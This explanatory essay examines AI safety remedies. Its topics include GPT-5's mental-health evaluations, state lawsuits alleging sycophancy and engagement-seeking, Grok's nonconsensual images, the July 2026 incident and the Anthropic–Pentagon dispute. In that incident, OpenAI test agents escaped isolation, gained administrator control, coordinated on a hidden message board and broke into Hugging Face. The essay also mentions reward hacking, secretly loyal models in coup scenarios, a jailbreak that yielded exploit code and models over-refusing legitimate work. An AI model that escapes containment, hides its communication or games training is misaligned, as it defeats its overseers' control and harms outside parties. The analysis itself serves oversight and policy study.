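OpenAI retrained GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians, who wrote model answers and rated responses. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the share of acceptable responses rose from 50.7 to 97.6 percent on emotional reliance and from 27.3 to 92.6 percent on mental health.

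Those gains probably overstate the improvement in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. It also used the same written guides to teach the model what a good answer looks like and to track its progress. Clinicians still found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, so the scores depend partly on who grades the responses.

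In August 2026, the research group Transluce published a test of 77 versions of models from several companies, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with fiction and roleplay about suicide. Transluce also studied how the consumer apps differ from the versions that most evaluators test, which suggests that a model's results may not carry over to the product.

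The 2026 system cards report harder versions of these tests. For the Astra card, OpenAI simulated users who keep pushing over a long conversation, and it graded every reply instead of only the last. Astra did better than its predecessor on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. For users it believes are under 18, OpenAI trained the model to refuse romantic roleplay and not to offer itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI's card for two related models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists another test, MentalHealthBench.

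The amount of time people spend with a model may matter as well as what it writes. OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times article, reports that the heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may chat more. But if heavy use causes some of the harm, a model could give an acceptable reply every time and still be bad for someone who talks to it for six hours a day.

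Neither of the October 2025 documents mentions revenue or targets for how much people use ChatGPT, and neither do the sections on teenagers and emotional reliance in the Astra card. OpenAI did write in an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, that it doesn't measure success by time spent. That is the right sort of statement, but outsiders can't check it, and the A/B tests OpenAI had described three months earlier measured "usage patterns", among other things.

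These safety documents don't mention the incentive, so they contain no mismatch between a social diagnosis and a technical remedy in the strict sense. But their break reminders have the same limitation as the reminder in the invented companion app, which shortened sessions without changing what the company earned from them. The documents also don't make clear how much OpenAI gains from long ChatGPT sessions. Many subscribers pay a flat fee, and a user who talks for hours uses more computing power.

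### The states' allegations and OpenAI's answer

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT has helped with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

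The states also argue that some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion are evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, blamed a race for size and user numbers, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). Florida, which sued in June, made the most direct claim about money. It alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a friend or even a romantic partner to maximize engagement and subscription revenue, the Miami Herald reported. The states still have to prove these claims.

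OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections in the model itself, and said no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards. It also told reporters that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. It wants rules for the whole industry and "not just one company".

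Most of this reply describes features and doesn't address the allegation about motive. The 15-minute average is relevant to motive, because teenagers would probably spend longer on ChatGPT if it hooked the typical one. But an average can hide a small group of heavy users. If 95 teenagers out of 100 spent five minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other five spent three hours, the average would be just under 14 minutes. The harms in the lawsuits would probably be concentrated among those five. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the full distribution of daily use.

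The GPT-4o episode offers some evidence for each side. OpenAI released a flattering model because users responded well to it, which is roughly the mechanism the states describe. But it withdrew the model within days, despite some embarrassment, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to make people dependent. Carelessness about what it was rewarding seems to explain that one update better, though OpenAI would need better launch decisions just as much under either explanation.

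The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and stronger protections for users, and to impose penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The orders could require more of the technical remedies OpenAI already uses. The penalties, like product liability, would make harm more expensive for the company and leave it to find the cheapest way to prevent that harm.

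### Grok's images and the European ban

People used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of women into sexualized images without their consent, which caused worldwide outrage in early 2026. Many of the victims weren't Grok users, so a safeguard that detects distress in the user would not protect them.

In January 2026, the social network X, where Grok answers users' posts, responded by restricting Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. Later that month, it announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The subscriber limit makes abusers easier to identify, because they have to pay, but it also gives people who want the tools a reason to subscribe. These filters act much more directly on the harm, and if they work well, they protect people whatever the company's motives are.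 However, the company that released the tool without adequate filters also decides how strict the new ones are and how long they stay.

European lawmakers took part of that decision away from the company. In May 2026 they agreed to ban AI systems that generate such images, which Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes as a response to the Grok scandal. The agreement covers sexual or intimate content made without consent and child sexual abuse material. Companies may not put a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content, or sell one "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Part of the ban also applies to those who deploy the systems. The ban sits in Article 5 of the AI Act and has applied since December 2, 2026, as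 Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records.

The first prohibition is aimed at apps that exist to undress people, for which no filter would make sense. The second matters more for a general chatbot such as Grok. It keeps the technical remedy, since a filter is the obvious safety measure, but makes the filter a condition of selling the product. Companies can no longer lawfully drop the filter in Europe after a bad quarter, or win European users from rivals by not having one. For this one harm, the law limits how developers can compete, which neither an access limit nor a voluntary filter does.

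The ban has weaknesses. Somebody has to decide what counts as "reasonable", and companies will want to interpret the word in their own favor. Companies that run apps from outside Europe may ignore the law. The ban also does not address the wish to humiliate women. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers responsible, as saying that this is the purpose of these apps. The ban has applied for only a few days, so nobody knows yet whether it reduces the number of images.

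### Could a system card cover incentives?

A card could say quite a lot about incentives without becoming an essay on capitalism. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update already contains much of what an outsider would need. A card could state:

- which reward signals came from users' approval or behavior, and whether their influence had grown since the last model
- which usage figures the company looked at before launch
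- whether any testers objected, and who overruled them
- how use is spread across users, including the heaviest 1 percent

The first three items concern a particular release, and the company has the information when it publishes the card. The fourth would have to come later or describe the previous model, because hardly anyone has used the new one yet.

Georgetown Law (2025) lists similar remedies for sycophantic chatbots, including publishing who authorized each release, tying employees' and leaders' performance reviews to safety, and separating safety decisions from efforts to increase revenue. Dozens of state attorneys general also asked for that separation in a letter to OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, although such letters have no legal force (Gizmodo, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter From Dozens of State Attorneys General*).

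A system card is a poor place to report how a company pays its staff and makes money. Bonuses and business models don't change with each new AI model, and the researchers who run the tests are unlikely to control either. A periodic risk report would be a better place, because it covers the whole company and can track the same figures from year to year. It would also cover months when the company changes its product through updates too small to get a card.

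Companies have reasons not to disclose, in a system card or anywhere else, whether usage figures or revenue influenced a launch. An admission that usage figures did would help any lawyer suing over the product's design. Leaving it out is also risky, since the states' main charge is that OpenAI misled people about safety, but a company's lawyers will probably worry more about a written admission. If a card did state that revenue played no part in a launch, only someone with access to the launch records could check. State investigators may be the first to try. A coalition led by New York and California is examining user engagement at OpenAI, among other matters, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

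## What did OpenAI fix after its agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. The incident is a good case for checking whether remedies match the failures that were diagnosed, because OpenAI describes decisions its staff made before the breach and gives a numbered list of its remedies.

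### What staff knew and decided

The trouble began in training, well before the breach. From May, agents that should have worked separately left each other messages in shared software, and some reached the internet although OpenAI had blocked their access. OpenAI reports four points at which its staff noticed part of this or could have acted on it:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw agents on the internet without permission.
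- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- **July 5 and 6:** After the shared software failed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and closed the weakness they had found. The leaders responsible for the response didn't recognize that the message board existed or why the agents' communication mattered.
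- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

By early July, two groups of staff had seen the message board, but the leaders deciding what to repair after the outage and when to restart apparently didn't know about it. OpenAI doesn't explain who approved the restart, or why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. The on-call staff may have expected a hacking test to produce suspicious activity and taken the alert as a sign that it was working, or nobody may have wanted to interrupt an expensive test. OpenAI's account doesn't contain enough evidence to tell which. There had also been little visible damage early on, and Rasmussen expected people to drift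 toward the limits of safety in that situation.

OpenAI accepts that its response was part of the problem. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a companion post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes that they "should" have, and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Those weaknesses are a social cause, and IANS, a firm of security analysts, puts that cause in the title of *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

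But OpenAI also names several technical causes. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those 198 did most of the misbehaving. The software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble wasn't running during these tests. We should expect many technical remedies for these causes, so their number alone doesn't show that OpenAI ignored the role of its own decisions.

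### Counting the measures

OpenAI's plan of action has 34 numbered measures: 14 on the security of its research infrastructure, 3 on monitoring, 13 on alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend), and 4 on incident response. If we sort them by heading, the 4 incident response measures are organizational and the other 30 are technical.

Two measures under the technical headings also change how staff make decisions. One of the monitoring measures sends the most severe alerts to staff at any hour. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. One of the alignment measures, which appears in a list of training methods, sets thresholds for when staff will contain a model immediately, when they will correct the training run, and when they will wait until the next run.

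OpenAI writes that under the 30-minute rule, staff are "expected to pause the relevant activity", and that it is still working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. CyberScoop, a security news site, instead reported that unresolved problems will pause the work automatically, which would make this measure entirely technical.

Nine more measures have a weaker organizational part. Two are tools that let responders stop tests quickly, and one includes internet access that OpenAI grants case by case. The other six are security tests, model evaluations and audits, which change how the company checks its work. A very generous reader could also count the five measures that detect suspicious activity, because they require staff to read the alerts.

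| Way of counting | Purely technical | With an organizational part | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| By OpenAI's headings | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| By whether the measure itself sets rules for people's decisions | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| Also counting stop tools, case-by-case access, tests and audits | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| Also counting every detector | 14 | 20 | 0 |

The organizational share ranges from 12 to 59 percent, depending on how the definitions are read. The second row seems to me the most sensible reading. The last seems too broad, because it would count a smoke alarm as an organizational remedy.

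 No way of counting produces an institutional measure.

The count also gives every measure the same weight. OpenAI divides reinforcement learning into seven measures, while a single incident-response measure covers who may pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. The list also leaves out some of the most disruptive steps OpenAI took, which were organizational decisions that delayed its research. The company paused reinforcement learning on models it intended to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and moved staff to security and alignment work.

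### Do the measures reach the decisions?

A better check is to draw a line from the measures to each of the four decisions.

| What happened | Measure that acts on it | What the plan leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A team's observations in May didn't inform the response in July | A protocol for escalating what employees or monitors notice | How staff will learn to recognize a new kind of warning |
| On-call staff let the test continue in June | Severity triggers, and a pause unless the alert is a false positive | What counts as a false positive |
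| Leaders missed the significance of the agents' messages | Named safety and security teams that must join a response | Which teams |
| OpenAI resumed testing on July 7 | Clear rights to decide, including on restarts | Who decides, and on what evidence |

Every row has a remedy, so there is no clear mismatch between these decisions and the measures in the plan. The few organizational measures address the right problems. For example, the severity triggers will cover unauthorized coordination between agents, which staff had seen in May and June. But in August these measures were still largely promises. OpenAI was still "developing" the triggers and said it "will identify" the teams. Some technical measures were also unfinished.

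The plan does less to address the reasons behind the decisions. An escalation rule sets out when staff should stop a test, but it doesn't reduce what they or their managers lose by stopping. OpenAI doesn't discuss whether deadlines, staffing or the wish for results influenced anyone. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from OpenAI's employees and that the company treats the problem as mostly prosaic. Without that reasoning, an outsider can't tell whether the on-call staff lacked a rule, lacked information or felt unable to stop the test, and each would call for a different remedy.

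OpenAI writes that the technical report covers technical lessons, and that it is separately continuing to review how it responds to such incidents and the "operating practices" that shaped its response. This division is reasonable because a company can fix a network vulnerability long before it understands why its staff misjudged an alert.

Technical remedies can also make up for poor decisions. If the isolation had held, the advice on June 27 would have harmed nobody outside OpenAI. In early experiments after the incident, the standard instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold in some cases. But OpenAI runs hacking tests with reduced safeguards to learn what the models can do without them, so somebody will still have to decide when a model may run that way and when to stop it.

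### Would an earlier alarm have prevented the breach?

OpenAI's best evidence for its new monitoring is a reconstruction of the incident. The company writes that its current system for reading models' reasoning would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running. That would have been plenty of time to stop a test.

However, the security tool had already alerted OpenAI on June 27, two weeks before the breach began on July 11. The people who investigated the alert correctly identified the test and the message board, but advised that the test could go on. A page on July 9 or 10 would have helped only if the people who received it had decided differently.

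They might well have done so. The June alert concerned suspicious network activity, which responders had to interpret. The new monitors read what the agents write while they work, and some agents had written that their actions were probably unauthorized, which a responder would find harder to dismiss. The agents' behavior in July was also worse than what staff had seen in June.

The 30-minute rule would also help, because staff now need proof that an alert is false to keep a test running. In June, they apparently needed a reason to stop the test. The activity in June was real, so the rule would have favored a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. But a tired responder could still dismiss such an alert as a false positive because the test itself involves hacking. The monitor and the rule therefore depend on each other, and OpenAI's claim about the extra day concerns only the monitor.

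The reconstruction probably also overstates how well the monitor works. For its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using what it had learned about this incident. It doesn't make clear how many of those improvements are in the system it says would have raised the alarm. A monitor tuned on one incident should do well at detecting that incident, but may do worse on the next one.

OpenAI's eventual goal is to shut down severe cases automatically. This technical remedy for a human failure could be a good one, because hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours and a response that waits for a person may come too late. But staff would still choose what triggers a shutdown, and someone would still approve the restart, as someone did on July 7.

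### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the agents' behavior. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

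OpenAI set the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their data came from the last week of that period. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists what the agreement left out:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach went
- how well OpenAI conducted its own investigation
- whether its planned remedies would work

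The investigation covered the period that included the June 27 advice and the July 7 restart, but judging them was outside its scope. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. So no outsider has publicly confirmed OpenAI's account of its decisions or its claim about the extra day of warning.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, except for the general scope and terms of their work. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, because they had so much data to analyze, and they warn that they may have missed some of its errors.

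Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting independent researchers and accept that it may have had legitimate reasons for the limits. But they object that the company under investigation chose the investigators, decided what they saw, and will decide what to do about the findings. They quote Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, who argued that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer this access. The Decoder reported before the outside assessment that METR had already urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

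The criticism seems right about the remedies in particular. The investigators could establish what the agents did, and OpenAI's 13 alignment measures can draw on that work. Nobody outside the company established what the staff who read the alert did. The board's Safety and Security Committee provided oversight, but that is an internal check.

### What has changed since August

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the results of its process review by early December. It has published some organizational plans and a good deal about its technical safeguards.

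On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Other dangerous industries already use safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's guidelines cover operations and incident investigation as well as technical safeguards. The requirement could address the July 7 restart more directly than anything in the August plan, because staff would have to justify continuing instead of waiting for a reason to stop. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

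In October, OpenAI said it had rebuilt its isolation, tested it by attacking it with its own strongest models, and resumed frontier training (*Securing our frontier model training environment*). On November 9, it announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads that resembles one promised in the plan.

OpenAI published a broader account of its safeguards on November 18. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. For research workloads, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Unlike the June alert, the automatic stop wouldn't depend on someone making the right decision. The 35-second stop is much faster than the August rule, but a person still has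 to order it.

Outside scrutiny has grown too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The August investigation couldn't judge safeguards. The new arrangement has protocols for setting the scope, resolving disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. But this is still an organizational remedy, because OpenAI invited the assessors and no law requires it to keep them.

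OpenAI's October policy paper contains the institutional remedies missing from the plan. In it, OpenAI cites the incident as a reason for stronger standards across the industry and asks governments to require developers to secure their systems. That request doesn't bind OpenAI unless lawmakers act on it. Unlike METR and Redwood, state investigators already don't need OpenAI's permission to ask why the test continued after June 27. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident in August, and other states asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

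## Can technical safeguards stop a government or company from misusing AI?

Developers usually defend against misuse by spotting bad customers and cutting them off. If a criminal asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, the company can read the conversation, close the account and call the police. Institutional misuse, meaning harmful use of AI by a government, company or other organization with authority over people, is much harder to stop this way. A government agency may have legal authority for what it does, and it may run the model on a classified network that the developer can't monitor. It often decides what counts as misuse, by writing the policy or interpreting the law. Executives at an AI company are in a similar position, because they control the staff who maintain the safeguards.

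In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department fought publicly over who should set limits on the use of AI.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic allowed them some uses it denied ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but its usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the defense department demanded a contract allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

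In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave a mostly technical argument for the exception on weapons and a mostly legal one for the exception on surveillance. He wrote that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, though fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defense. On surveillance, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that this kind of mass surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. His company's remedy for that legal gap was a term in a contract.

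On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do business with the company. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed in early March.

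The department objected to a supplier having a veto. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Anthropic replied that its exceptions covered broad areas of use and that it had never wanted a role in operational decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) sided with the department and argued that a vendor who reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

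The two exceptions that Amodei called "safeguards" were contract terms, not software. The district court's order describes the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically because it couldn't read the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the tool couldn't block anything. Anthropic would probably never have found out if an agency had quietly used Claude to profile Americans.

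The department's worry about unreliable models still had some basis. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A refusal like that during a military operation could be very dangerous. We should take this worry more seriously when a developer builds a limit more firmly into a model.

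Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable to fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree to rehear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

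Both cases are about how far the government may go in punishing a supplier. Lin noted that nobody disputes the department's freedom to choose its AI vendor. Even if Anthropic wins both cases, the department can buy a model from a company that doesn't insist on the two limits, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many to choose from.

### What OpenAI agreed to

A few hours after Hegseth's order, he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement in principle to use OpenAI's models instead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, observers suspected that the agreement's safeguards were weaker than those Hegseth had just rejected. OpenAI responded that they were stronger, and published some of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

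The contract permits use for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused to accept, but bars the department from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". After what The Intercept (2026) describes as widespread criticism of vague terms, the two sides added a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, won't use the service without a new agreement.

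The ban on using bought data is a gain because it covers the practice Amodei had described as legal. But it applies to "deliberate" surveillance, so the parties could disagree about a project that collects Americans' data as a side effect. The weapons clause is weaker. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so the department can't loosen the limit by rewriting its own policy. But in the published text, the sentence about human control has no date, while a sentence about testing cites a dated version of the department's weapons directive. A government lawyer could argue that the human control requirement depends on whatever the policy is at the time.

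OpenAI relies on more than the contract. It runs the models on cloud servers with its own filters and doesn't install them on military devices. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the department. If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract.

| Kind of limit | What it could prevent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Uses that officials would avoid if they had promised to | The company can't detect a breach, or the government changes supplier |
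| Law | The same abuse by any agency, with any company's model | The law permits the practice, or secrecy hides a violation |
| Cleared staff | Projects that officials would struggle to explain to an outsider | Staff see only part of the work, or their employer fears losing the customer |
| Technical safeguard | Requests that look abusive, and uses that need a model on the device | The request looks ordinary, or someone turns the safeguard off |

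OpenAI argues that keeping models in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the weapon itself. That seems right for a drone that must keep working when its radio link is jammed. The argument is less convincing for a system with a reliable connection, which could presumably receive its targets from a model in a data center. The filters and the contract would have to prevent that use.

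Access to the cloud gives OpenAI a chance to detect a breach, which Anthropic did not have. How much this helps depends on what a breach looks like to the developer.

### Profiling citizens, one ordinary step at a time

Imagine an analyst at a government agency that has bought a month of phone location records and a marketing database. Over an afternoon, she asks a model to:

1. remove duplicate entries from both datasets
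2. match each phone to the address where it spends the night
3. list the phones that were near a certain square on three dates
4. write a page on each owner, covering their job, relatives and travel

The analyst would make the same requests whether investigating bombs planted in the square on those three dates, which may be ordinary detective work, or listing dissidents who protested against the government on those dates.

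A filter could recognize personal data, count the people involved, and detect that the model is writing profiles of private individuals. It could block the job if it covered more than a certain number of people, which would at least slow mass surveillance. A capable model might also recognize the dates of well-known protests.

But a filter couldn't determine whether a judge had approved the search, how the agency got the records, or what would happen to the people on the list. It would detect little if the analyst did the first three steps with ordinary database software and asked the model only for summaries, a few at a time.

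Anthropic describes the same difficulty in computer security, where it says legitimate and harmful hacking work differ in who is doing it and "under what authorization". Its cybersecurity filter also classes the use of public sources to identify people as low-risk. That's sensible for a filter meant to stop cyberattacks, but it means that strong protection against one hazard can do almost nothing about another.

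Abuse is also rare, so even an accurate filter can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency sends a million requests a day and 100 of them are abusive. A filter that catches 95 percent of the abuse and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else would raise about 20,000 alerts a day, of which 95 would be real. If the filter blocked every request it flagged, the agency would have good reason to demand its removal. If it sent them to reviewers, the reviewers would need security clearances and the authority to ask what the work was for.

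A better design would combine the software with an outside check. The model could require a warrant number before linking bought records to named people, and keep a permanent log that a court could compare with the warrants it had issued. This would make secret searches difficult, though the software couldn't determine whether a search was justified.

### When the people in charge are the threat

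Surveillance could be a step toward officials or company executives using AI to take power illegally. Company safety frameworks mostly treat powerful insiders as a security problem, and none of the capability thresholds described earlier measures how much a model would help someone stage a coup. Company risk reports probably have much the same gap, since they assess hazards the frameworks have already identified.

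Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Today, even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. The paper describes three ways advanced AI could remove that need. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves.

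The paper prescribes remedies of all three kinds:

- Technical: train models to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, inspect models and their training data for secret loyalties, and secure them even against senior executives.
- Organizational: have several independent groups test the models, share information about what they can do and how the company uses its computing power, and give several outside parties access to the best ones.
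- Institutional: require all this through purchasing rules and legislation, strengthen oversight of AI companies, buy military AI from several suppliers, and let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup.

The combination makes sense because each kind of remedy compensates for a failure of another. An executive who could order engineers to remove a refusal from a model would find that harder to do if outsiders were also testing the model. A president who could ignore a company's advice would have more trouble misusing a military whose AI systems came from several suppliers and followed the law.

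Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures on the way to taking power, but thinks some would survive, including terms of service enforced by software, because a leader can't remove them alone. The events of 2026 suggest that this is too optimistic. Software didn't enforce Anthropic's terms, but even if it had, Trump's order to stop using Claude would have removed the limits along with the model. Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for one company's secretly loyal model to control an army, but it also lets a government turn to another supplier when one refuses. Using several suppliers works much better if the law requires them all to have the same limits.

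Under a June 2026 executive order, parts of the US government can get new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. This arrangement is nowhere near a coup, but it shows that exclusive access is already a practical question. Early access helps officials find dangers before release, but it also gives them a period in which few outsiders can tell what the model can do.

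### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government also has power over which models others can use. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with strong filters against cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

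On June 12, after learning of the Amazon report, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic said in a statement, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted the next day, that the government's letter "did not provide specific details" of its concern.

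*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that the government had never used export controls on an AI model before. At the time, Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and said it had received only "verbal evidence", while the administration cited a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS expected more jailbreaks, since no model is immune to them, and objected that the government had no established process for judging how serious one was. It recommended that two federal agencies receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the danger.

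The government had some reason to act fast. If the jailbreak had given attackers a powerful new weapon, studying it carefully for two weeks before acting would have been too slow. But that argument is strongest for the first few days, and the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted until June 30.

Anthropic later reported that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, the suspension kept very little from attackers. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The company restored access on July 1.

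The filter fixed the jailbreak, but Anthropic and CNAS had both identified another problem, which was that companies and officials had no agreed way to judge one. In early July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it had been developing with partners. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
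- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can attackers find out about it?

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which assessors may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets a 0, whatever the other answers are. For example, a jailbreak that let a model discover the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Today that jailbreak would score 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

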